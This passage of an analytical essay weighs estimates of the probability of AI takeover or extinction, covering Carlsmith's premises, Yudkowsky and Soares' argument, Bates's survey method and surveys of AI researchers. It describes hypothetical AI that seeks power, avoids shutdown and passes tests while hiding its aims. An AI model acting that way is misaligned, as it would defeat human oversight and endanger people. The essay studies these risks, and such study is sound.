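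Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, criticized this reasoning in 2024 by showing that it would also imply that machine learning doesn't work. Suppose a network has to sort 20 pictures into cats and dogs, and is given the right answers for ten. There are 1,024 ways to label the other ten, and only one is correct. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would have about a 0.1% chance of getting them all right, and it would do no better on new pictures than a coin toss. In fact, trained networks often do very well on new pictures, because training heavily favours some patterns over others.

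Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the assumption that possibilities we can't tell apart are equally likely. That assumption gives different answers depending on how someone describes the possibilities. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we treat all lengths as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the next cube's side is under half a metre. If we treat all volumes as equally likely, the chance for the same cube is 12.5%. Goals are much harder to count than cubes, since "make paperclips" could be one goal or a million, one for each design of paperclip.

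Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who has used a counting argument himself, replied that a sound argument should count the programs a network could learn rather than its outward behaviours. Simple programs then get much more weight, because many settings of a network can produce the same simple pattern, and it is no longer surprising that networks generalise. This seems a reasonable fix, but the conclusion now depends on whether wanting to help people is simpler for a network to learn than wanting something else and behaving well for strategic reasons, which nobody can yet measure. Belrose and Pope's objection therefore removes a reason to expect misaligned aims but gives little reason to expect good ones.

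### The case for near-certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a far more confident conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. Yudkowsky is the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) calls the institute probably the first organised group dedicated to preventing AI from destroying the world.

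The argument begins with how developers make AI. They adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, and they understand little of what goes on inside. Many different drives can produce the same good behaviour. An AI that learns to paint a barn red might care about red barns, or it might like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approval. These drives would lead to different behaviour once the system was smart enough to have more options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes. Humans came to enjoy sweet food and sex, and later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

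They then argue from instrumental convergence that, whatever strange things a superintelligence came to want, keeping humans alive and in charge would almost never be the best way to get them. They do not claim to know how it would win. They compare it to a strong chess engine, which a person can expect to lose to without being able to predict its moves. Finally, they argue that people would get only one attempt, because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

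Critics have good replies to several parts of the argument. Developers can train a system in many situations, look for unwanted drives and penalise them, whereas evolution had no foresight and no goal of making humans care about their genes as such. An imperfect result also need not be catastrophic, because a system might have some odd preferences and still have a firm aversion to killing people, which training can target directly. Systems too weak to succeed might try to seize power and fail, giving people a warning and a chance to stop or change their methods. Somewhat weaker AI systems might also help with safety research.

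Yudkowsky and Soares answer that all these safeguards apply to systems that people can still control. A system smart enough to recognise a test could pass it whatever its aims, and at some point developers have to move from systems that couldn't take over to one that could, without being able to test that step first. This is a serious point, and nobody has shown how to make that move safely. But it explains why people might fail without showing that they almost certainly would. Near-certainty requires every possible way of avoiding takeover to be very unlikely to work. For some of these, the main evidence is a comparison with evolution, a single case that differs from AI training in relevant ways.

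The chess comparison has a similar weakness. People are sure that the engine will win because engines have beaten strong players in thousands of games. No comparable record exists for a contest between a superintelligence and humanity, where the rules are unclear and humans would start with control of the factories and the power supply. The comparison still makes it reasonable to expect that a much smarter opponent would find moves that people haven't thought of, but it doesn't establish how much smarter the opponent would need to be.

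### From possible to probable

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician and Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers (2026), an informed outsider, works through these arguments with unusual candor. He had long worried more about climate change than about AI. In an unpublished three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025, he mainly objected that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now regards most of what he said then as the first layer of a debate in which every obvious objection has a known reply, and every reply has further replies.

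Gowers found Yudkowsky and Soares' book better than he had expected and useful for organising his thoughts. He wants readers to take the problem more seriously, but says he is "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position. He has nevertheless joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians who work on AI safety, because he thinks the stakes are enormous and does not know how worried he ought to be. He notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

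Someone with Gowers's training could understandably follow the arguments and still not arrive at a probability. In the example of the room, two-thirds of the possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. If training made each goal that accepts shutdown 1,000 times as likely as each goal that avoids it, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown would fall to about 0.2%. If training instead made each goal that avoids shutdown ten times as likely as each goal that accepts it, perhaps because systems that keep running finish more tasks, the probability would rise to about 95%. The theorem holds in both cases. The size and direction of the bias depend on how developers train their systems and what those systems learn. Even an agent that was certain to avoid shutdown would need the ability and the opportunity to take over.

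## Estimates made by multiplying the steps of an argument

A forecaster can turn arguments like these into a number by listing everything that would have to happen before a catastrophe, estimating how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the probabilities. The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070.

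### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

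| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
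| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first five premises together describe an AI takeover, so Carlsmith's figures imply a 5.4% chance of one by this route.

Some of these estimates are much better supported than others. The 65% for the first premise comes from his forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in the report. For the second, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, but allows a 20% chance that collections of specialised systems will do the work instead. He found the third premise the hardest to judge. Since power is useful for so many aims, he expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek it in any situation. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the situations it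 actually meets, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release.

The second and third premises raise his estimate for the fourth. If safe systems are much harder to build and the incentives are strong, he expects the least careful developers to go ahead and others to feel pressure to follow. But smaller incidents would probably provide warnings, and companies have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. He gives the fifth premise 40% because damage on the scale of six Hurricane Katrinas is far less than the loss of all human control. He admits he hadn't thought much about the sixth.

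This layout lets critics say exactly which premises they dispute. Thorstad, who still treats these premises as a leading version of the argument, notes that some critics doubt that anyone can build such systems by 2070, while others deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. Thorstad's own objection is to the support for the third and fourth premises. Readers can also substitute their own numbers. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah did this in the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's figures. He got 3%, then raised this to about 4% because he thought he had set the fourth premise's probability too low.

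The closeness of these two results is little evidence that the method is precise. Six steps at 90% each give a 53% chance of catastrophe, and six steps at 50% each give 1.6%. Even adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

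In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. Faster AI progress can't explain the whole change. Even if the first premise were certain, the probabilities of the other five would multiply to only 7.9%, so he must also have become more pessimistic about a later step or about routes to catastrophe that the argument leaves out. In November 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he wrote that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He added that working through the most promising plan for safe superintelligence in detail had made him more pessimistic. This figure could be anything from 10% to 99%, and it has no deadline. He also didn't break it into steps, so we can't tell which of the six numbers he would now change.

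### Does splitting an argument make the estimate too low?

Yudkowsky argues that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps tend to get estimates that are too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that, when estimating a later step, people find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose that six steps all depend on how hard advanced AI is to control. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if control is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers the two equally likely should give the first step 60%. If they also give 60% to every later step, they will get a 4.7% chance that all six happen. The correct answer is 27%, the average of 53% (if control is hard) and 0.07% (if it is easy). Each step that happens is evidence that control is hard, so the estimate for the next step should rise, reaching about 90% for the sixth.

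Carlsmith was aware of this danger and raised his fourth figure accordingly. It is harder to tell whether he raised the fifth enough. To estimate it, he had to imagine a world that has built APS systems, failed to make them safe, deployed them anyway and already suffered a trillion-dollar disaster, and then judge how well that world would respond.

People also hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%. A forecaster who divides a nearly certain event into 20 steps and cautiously gives each step 95% gets 36% for the whole event. To check for this, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He considered this a weak check because he was so used to thinking in terms of the original six.

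*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) surveyed 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk. It asked for their probability that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It also asked for a probability for each step of an argument modelled on Carlsmith's. The average direct answer was 23%, while multiplying the average answers to the steps gave 19%. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39% and 30%. Splitting the question into steps therefore lowered the estimate by about a fifth in both cases, which is small compared with the disagreement between people. However, the sample is small, and because the same people answered both versions, some may have tried to make their answers agree.

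Multi-step estimates also leave out other routes to the same disaster. A laboratory might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without a strong incentive. A system might seize power without having all three APS properties. Carlsmith therefore treats 5% as a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two, though he calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled". Even with the adjustment, his estimate excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power.

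The wording of the steps can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose one list gives six things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and another gives six things that must all go right to prevent one. A forecaster who answers "90%" to every item will get a 53% probability of catastrophe from the first list and 47% from the second, but one who answers "50%" will get 1.6% and 98%. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented Carlsmith's work, one reader objected that a 5% risk means being 95% sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith later included a version of the argument about how things could go well. But he got its figures by subtracting each of his original ones from 100%, so we can't tell from it whether he would have chosen different numbers had he started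 with that version.

Direct guesses can also be unreliable, because people tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though the first event includes the second. A vivid account of an AI takeover could likewise seem more probable than it is to someone who doesn't consider how many things it requires.

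In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere describes social pressure in his circles to treat Carlsmith's method as discredited because Soares had argued that it is biased. When a careful breakdown gives a low number, he says, the method might be biased, or the catastrophe might depend on several separate things going wrong. He would put some probability on each explanation, and leans towards the second. Considering both explanations seems more sensible than dismissing either kind of estimate. Someone whose direct guess is 30% but whose steps multiply to 3% has reason to look for a step they underrated or a requirement they forgot.

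### A multi-step case against near-certainty

A blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the same method to oppose Yudkowsky and Soares' near-certainty. It lists five ways in which humanity might escape and gives each a probability on the assumption that the previous ones have failed:

- Nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training turns out to be enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment (70%).
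- Better alignment methods solve the problem (70%).
- AI systems try something terrible before they are strong enough to succeed, and people shut the technology down (60%).
- The AI systems are unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%, or 2.6%. The reviewer notes that if each had a 90% chance of failing, humanity would still have a 41% chance of escaping. To be 95% sure of catastrophe, someone would need to think that each was about 99% likely to fail.

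This is a good reason to doubt near-certainty, unless the five would fail together. Yudkowsky and Soares think that safeguards work only on systems people can still control, so a single failure of control could defeat several of them at once. The same objection applies to the 2.6%. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than the reviewer had hoped, and 70% for better methods may be too high. Lowering the third and fourth figures to 40% each would triple the result to 7.8%. The reviewer also calls 2.6% a p(doom), but gives a separate probability of perhaps 8% that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Counting those outcomes as doom would make the figure about four times as high.

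### Treating each step as a range

Someone who gives a step in the argument a 40% probability may think anything from 10% to 80% is reasonable. Bates, a health economist by training, argues that this uncertainty makes the overall risk much lower than most people think. Bates's method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

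For each of the six steps, Bates's program picked one of the survey answers at random. It multiplied the six picks and repeated the process 5,000 times. One very low pick makes a result small, and high picks can't make up for it because a probability can't exceed 100%. For instance, four picks of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth pick of 100% doesn't raise that. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. Bates summarised the results as a risk of 1.6%. Like the survey, this figure has no deadline and assumes that someone invents AGI, so it isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5% by 2070.

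The 1.6% depends heavily on what kind of average Bates used. An arithmetic mean adds the numbers up and divides by how many there are. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, which for two numbers is the square root, and it gives very small numbers much more influence. Suppose there are even odds that the true risk is 0.1% or 20%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, and the geometric mean is about 1.4%. (Bates took the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, but this makes little difference when risks are small.)

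Someone who has to make a decision should use the arithmetic mean. If 1,000 planets each face a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and another 1,000 each face a 20% risk, an average of 201 planets will suffer one, or about 10% of the total. An insurer who couldn't tell which planets were which and set prices using the geometric mean, 1.4%, would soon go bankrupt. The geometric mean can also give absurd results. If there is a 1% chance that the risk is zero and a 99% chance that it is 50%, the geometric mean is zero.

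The geometric mean can legitimately be used to combine the forecasts of several people who have each considered all the evidence. Jaime Sevilla, a researcher who usually recommends the geometric mean of odds for this purpose, pointed to two large comparisons in which it did better than the arithmetic mean. But he recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions can't all be true. Bates presented the results as a range of possible worlds, each with a different risk, so this second recommendation applies to them.

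The comparison with aliens also fails here. If God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations for heads and none for tails, the average number would be five billion, yet there would be a 50% chance that humans are alone. The average is misleading because people want to know the probability that humans are alone. With AI, Bates averaged probabilities of the catastrophe itself, and their arithmetic mean is the probability that a decision-maker needs.

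Readers had another objection, which was that the program mixed answers from different people. Suppose one person gives every step 90% and another gives every step 30%. Their own totals are 53% and 0.07%, with an arithmetic mean of 27%. If a program picks each step at random from one person or the other, the arithmetic mean of the results falls to 4.7%. The mixing treats the two people as if they disagreed about six unrelated questions, when one of them may simply be more pessimistic about AI in general. In reply, Bates recalculated the results without mixing:

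| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing cut the arithmetic mean by almost half, but the choice of average changed the result much more. The survey figures most relevant to a decision put the risk at roughly 10% to 17%, not 1.6%.

Bates argues more convincingly that a single number can hide what people most need to find out. If the risk is either 0.1% or 20%, learning which would be extremely valuable, because the two call for very different responses. The survey results suggest that the step most worth investigating may be whether an AI system with the power to do great damage would go on to disempower humanity. The experts gave this an average probability of 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents, and the two groups differed much less on the other steps. However,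 the spread of answers measures disagreement among 42 people, and Bates accepts that all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a perfect average of the steps would be wrong if the steps were badly chosen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way of allowing for this. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they say, the result is really the probability of the disaster if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

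P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A), which we can call the fallback risk, is its probability if the argument is flawed.

They were thinking mainly of tiny estimates, such as those in safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

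Scientists probably make serious mistakes in at least one paper in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would have to be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Another study found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

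Carlsmith's calculation is so simple that anyone can check it. The doubts concern the theory of power-seeking and the choice of steps, and for these a flaw is much more likely than one in a thousand. Suppose his argument gives 5% and has a 70% chance of being sound. The total then depends on the fallback risk:

- If the fallback risk is 1%, the total is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.8%.
- If the fallback risk is 30%, the total is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%.

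The argument would be unsound, in the unusual sense used here, if the probabilities were badly misjudged, if the main danger came by another route, or if a concept such as "strategic awareness" did not fit real AI systems. A false premise would not make it unsound, because each of the six premises has a probability below 100% and the 5% therefore already includes that possibility. Sempere is especially worried about long chains of reasoning built from such loose concepts, and suggests asking separately whether the concepts are good enough and what the risk would be if they aren't. His own figures for 2070 show how much this can matter. He gives Carlsmith's first premise only about 40%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, but puts doom at around 10%, twice Carlsmith's original total.

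Nobody has a good way to estimate the fallback risk. Ord and colleagues say it is generally even harder to evaluate than the chance of a flaw. For a particle accelerator, physicists can at least point to the cosmic rays that have been hitting the Earth and other bodies at high energies for billions of years. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about missing precedents and theory applies even more strongly to the fallback risk than to the original estimate, because the fallback covers the cases in which the best available argument has failed. It can therefore only be a guess. In the example, changing that guess from 1% to 30% more than triples the total.

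Applying the formula to Carlsmith's 5% could also count the same doubt twice, because he writes that he had already tried to allow for two general worries when he chose his probabilities. One was that his scenario is very specific, and predictions of that sort are usually wrong. The other was that his friends and colleagues mostly worry about AI. To avoid double counting, a reader would have to know how much he had already adjusted the figure, and he describes the adjustment only as hazy.

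The formula is more useful against extreme estimates. Suppose an argument makes catastrophe 99% likely, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is unsound, and the fallback risk is 20%. The total is 83%. So someone can find Yudkowsky and Soares' reasoning very persuasive and still have no good reason to be nearly certain of its conclusion. For the same reason, a sceptic who thinks that takeover is impossible should allow for a mistake in their argument. A 10% chance of a mistake and a fallback risk of 10% would give a total of 1%.

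Additional arguments can reduce the uncertainty if they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being unsound, there is only a 9% chance that both are. But there are few independent arguments about AI takeover. Bates searched two online forums for models that gave a probability for every step on the way to an AI catastrophe and found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were by reviewers of his report who had assigned their own probabilities to his six steps.

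## Surveys of experts, the public and AI models

Thousands of survey respondents have given a single probability for an AI catastrophe, but very few people have published a probability for every step towards one. The survey figures show what respondents believed at the time. They are evidence about AI takeover only if the respondents know something relevant, can express it as a number, and resemble the people who didn't reply.

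### The largest survey of AI researchers

The often-quoted claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023 they emailed about 20,000 people who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered each of them $50 to take part. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Respondents got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the results for each wording:

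| What is the probability that... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause this? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes this? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause this within the next 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are roughly two to three times the medians because nobody can answer less than 0%, while some people answer 50% or more. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same median and mean as among the researchers who got the first wording. If the most worried of the five answered 95% instead, the mean would rise to 24.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

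The median therefore better reflects what a typical researcher thinks. A decision-maker who considered every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason as with Bates's survey. But that assumption is generous, because someone who misread the question and typed 100% raises the mean as much as someone who gave the same answer after years of thought.

The median probability for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI was twice the median for any catastrophe caused by AI, even though the first is one kind of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the 2022 survey had produced the same two medians. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine, as with the forecasters who were asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland.

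Nearly all respondents also answered a question that assumed machines would one day outperform humans at every task. They had to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. This category is at least as broad as the one in the first wording, so its mean ought to be at least as high. Perhaps people assign a lower probability to the worst outcome when they also have to consider the others.

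AI has changed a great deal since 2023, so newer answers would be valuable. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys asked different questions, and support for a slowdown doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher could want a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction, a 50% risk, or a fear of mass unemployment.

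### How the choice of respondents moves the result

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, many of them leaders in AI safety, for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers, and nine people gave 70% or more.

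The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover risks such as nuclear war and pandemics, although most of the respondents worry mainly about AI. Respondents also understood disempowerment in different ways. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was considerably more likely and not necessarily bad.

People who spend their careers on reducing a risk usually believed it was large before they started. A critic of the survey added that the organisers had mostly invited people with a similar outlook, and one organiser accepted that this was fair. The respondents could still be right, just as doctors who specialise in a disease may take it more seriously than other doctors because they know more about it. But a group that had formed around a mistaken fear would also give high estimates, so we can't tell from the survey which kind of group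 this is.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an even more worried group, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, they answered a question adapted from the first wording in the table. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The paper lists self-selection, a change to the question and two more years of AI progress among the likely reasons for the higher answers. Grace and colleagues cite a much lower estimate from a 2019 survey of 524 researchers from two of the same AI conferences, where the median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

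Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. Their average estimate was 21.5% for the danger from AI systems with capabilities such as deception and weapons design.

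The 21.5% is much higher than a 5% chance with no deadline, but it covers less severe outcomes. "Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone exceeded that loss threshold. The figure also includes deliberate misuse of AI by people. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line. The study helps compare AI risks with one another, but it doesn't give a probability of takeover. Having participants exchange reasons clears up misunderstandings, but it also makes their final answers less independent.

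### Did worried researchers select themselves?

One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the large survey, objected in a comment that researchers who see little danger may not have opened the survey, and would have given lower answers. Arithmetic alone can't rule this out, because if the 85% who didn't respond would all have answered 0%, the median for the whole group would be zero.

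A less extreme assumption about non-respondents is more informative. On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were 1.5 times as likely as others to take part, their true share would be about 48%. If they were twice as likely, it would be about 41%. The median would be below 5% in either case, but a large minority of AI researchers would still hold that view.

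Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that the bias is large and gives her reasons in AI Impacts' FAQ. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and human extinction first came up on the third page of questions. Of the people who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance. Only about 10% reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers must be a small minority. People who had given those impacts little or very little thought also had a median estimate of 5%.

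She accepts that smaller biases exist. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average researcher, and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, but gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average. This probably matters little, because senior and junior researchers gave similar answers about extremely bad outcomes.

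Grace's point about people who had barely considered the topic is a good answer to the suspicion that worried researchers produced the 5% figure, but a weaker one to the suspicion that hostile researchers chose not to respond. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 replied, and two of them said one reason was to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

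People who could hardly remember thinking about the question gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else, so their number may not rest on anything they know about AI. Perhaps people write 5% when something seems unlikely but they don't want to rule it out.

Some critics distrust the surveys because their funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both support work on AI risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anybody, and that much of it was used to pay respondents in order to reduce bias. Easy funding is less reassuring if it all comes from people with similar views. The public questions and anonymised answers are more reassuring, because readers can check the wording and redo the analysis.

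Even perfect sampling would not remove the shared errors that worry Narayanan and Kapoor. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), also warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who overrates how powerful AI will become could overrate both its benefits and its dangers. Grace argues that the forecasts refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, which seems right even if the true median is 1%. She also argues that governments have to act on guesses about the future anyway, so they may as well hear guesses from people who know the technology. She does not claim that the forecasts are reliable.

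### Does disagreement follow familiarity with the arguments?

If people were sceptical only because they hadn't heard the case for concern, we would have reason to give more weight to those who had. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, who were asked how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

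Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other see AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match the 63% figure.) The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

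The sample is small, and only 10% of the people Field contacted replied. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship. It is also unclear whether the knowledge or the worry came first, and a correlation between them doesn't show that the worry is justified. People who know many terms from climate science are probably more worried about the climate, but people who know many astrological terms are also more likely than others to believe in astrology, which has no basis in fact.

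In Grace's larger survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents, which suggests that familiarity makes a modest difference. Familiarity can't explain the disagreement between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, since both have heard the arguments many times. The clusters also don't divide everyone neatly. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

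### A 750,000-fold effect of wording

In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues published an experiment on question wording alongside the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest. They asked some college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Others gave it as a "1-in-X" chance after reading examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median was 5% in the first group and 1 in 15 million in the second, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a critique of a more recent expert survey. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. Grace and colleagues report that estimates of the risk from AI in the experiment also differed by nearly six orders of magnitude.

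Both groups probably chose a number that meant "unlikely" to them, so we shouldn't take the lower answer as what people really think. People mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election coverage, where 5% is small, and odds in connection with lotteries, where only one in several million is small. The lower answer, 1 in 15 million by 2100, also seems far too low, since it works out to about one in a billion a year for nuclear war, pandemics, AI and everything else together. The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

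It is hard to get a probability out of opinion polls, because someone can tick "somewhat likely" without having a number in mind. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The poll is good evidence that the fear is widespread, which matters to politicians, but it provides very little evidence of how large the danger is.

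It is less clear whether the effect extends to experts. Grace points out that a researcher who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that many typed 10% or more. She adds that researchers who have thought about the subject longer, and have presumably come across other examples of rare events, don't give lower figures.

Readers also raised the question in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which introduced the tournament. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and the superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that a much smaller effect could still matter, since even a ten-thousandfold drop in experts' estimates would turn a 5% risk into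 1 in 200,000.

The medians were similar across four questions in Grace's survey, which makes a change of that size hard to believe. But all four questions asked for percentages, so the survey didn't test it. Other changes of wording did strongly affect researchers' answers. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked almost the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. A future survey could easily settle the matter by asking a random half of the researchers for a 1-in-X chance.

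### What 241 language models answered

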